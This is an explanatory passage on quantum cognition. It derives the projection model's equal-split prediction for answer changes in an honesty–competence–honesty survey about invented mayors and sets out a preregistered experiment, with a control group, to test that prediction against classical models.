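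A simpler study could test the projection model against its classical rivals by asking question A, then B, then A again. Consider the people who say yes to A at first and no at the end. In between, they answered either yes or no to B, and the vectors for these two routes are (1 − A)BAψ and (1 − A)(1 − B)Aψ. Their sum is (1 − A)Aψ, which is zero because yes and no to A are perpendicular. The two vectors therefore have equal lengths and opposite directions, and the two routes are equally probable:

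p(A yes, B yes, A no) = p(A yes, B no, A no)

The same is true of changes from no to yes. Like the QQ equality, this holds for any angles, dimensions and starting state, and for any mixture of people. In the mayor example, a respondent who has called the mayor honest takes each route with probability 0.1875.

The projection model also predicts that some people will change their answer to A when asked it again after B, and it sets a minimum for their share of the sample. If p is the share who say yes to A when it is asked first, and Δ is how much asking A first changes the share who say yes to B, the minimum is Δ²/(2p(1 − p)). With p at 0.5 and an order effect of 20 points (Δ = 0.2), that is 8%.

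Researchers could test both predictions as follows:

1. In a pilot study, find six descriptions of invented mayors for which asking about honesty first changes the share of people who call the mayor competent by at least 20 points. Among people who call the mayor honest, the share who also call her competent should range from about 60% for one description to 90% for another.
2. Recruit 2,000 new people for each description. Ask 1,000 of them about honesty, competence and honesty again, in the same words, with a few minutes of puzzles before the last question.
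3. Ask another 500 about competence first, to measure the order effect. Ask the remaining 500 about honesty twice, with the same delay but an unrelated question in place of competence.
4. Register the predictions, the sample size and the analysis before collecting the main data.

Suppose that 80% of those who call a mayor honest then call her competent. The models disagree about where the changes from yes to no come from:

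| Model | Changes after yes to competence | Changes after no to competence |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 50% | 50% |
| Projection, with a fixed share of people copying their first answer | 50% | 50% |
| Repeat-choice, with random slips on the last question | 80% | 20% |
| People change only to match their answer on competence | 0% | 100% |

The control group shows how many changes come from slips alone. Researchers would subtract these, in proportion to the answers on competence, before testing for an even split. If the order effect appears but changes are no more common than in the control group, the projection model fails unless researchers add a memory for past answers. If changes are more common than in the control group but don't split evenly, the model fails even with the added assumption that a fixed share of people copy their first answer.

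An even split for a single mayor would not distinguish projection from a classical model that combined slips with matching, because the classical model could be tuned to give 50:50 when 80% call the mayor competent. With the same settings, it would give about 27:73 when the share is 60% and 69:31 when it is 90%, while projection requires 50:50 each time. People who toss a fair coin for every answer would also split evenly, but they would change their answers just as often in the control group. If the changes split evenly for all six mayors and were clearly more common than in the control group, quantum cognition would have its first distinctive constraint.
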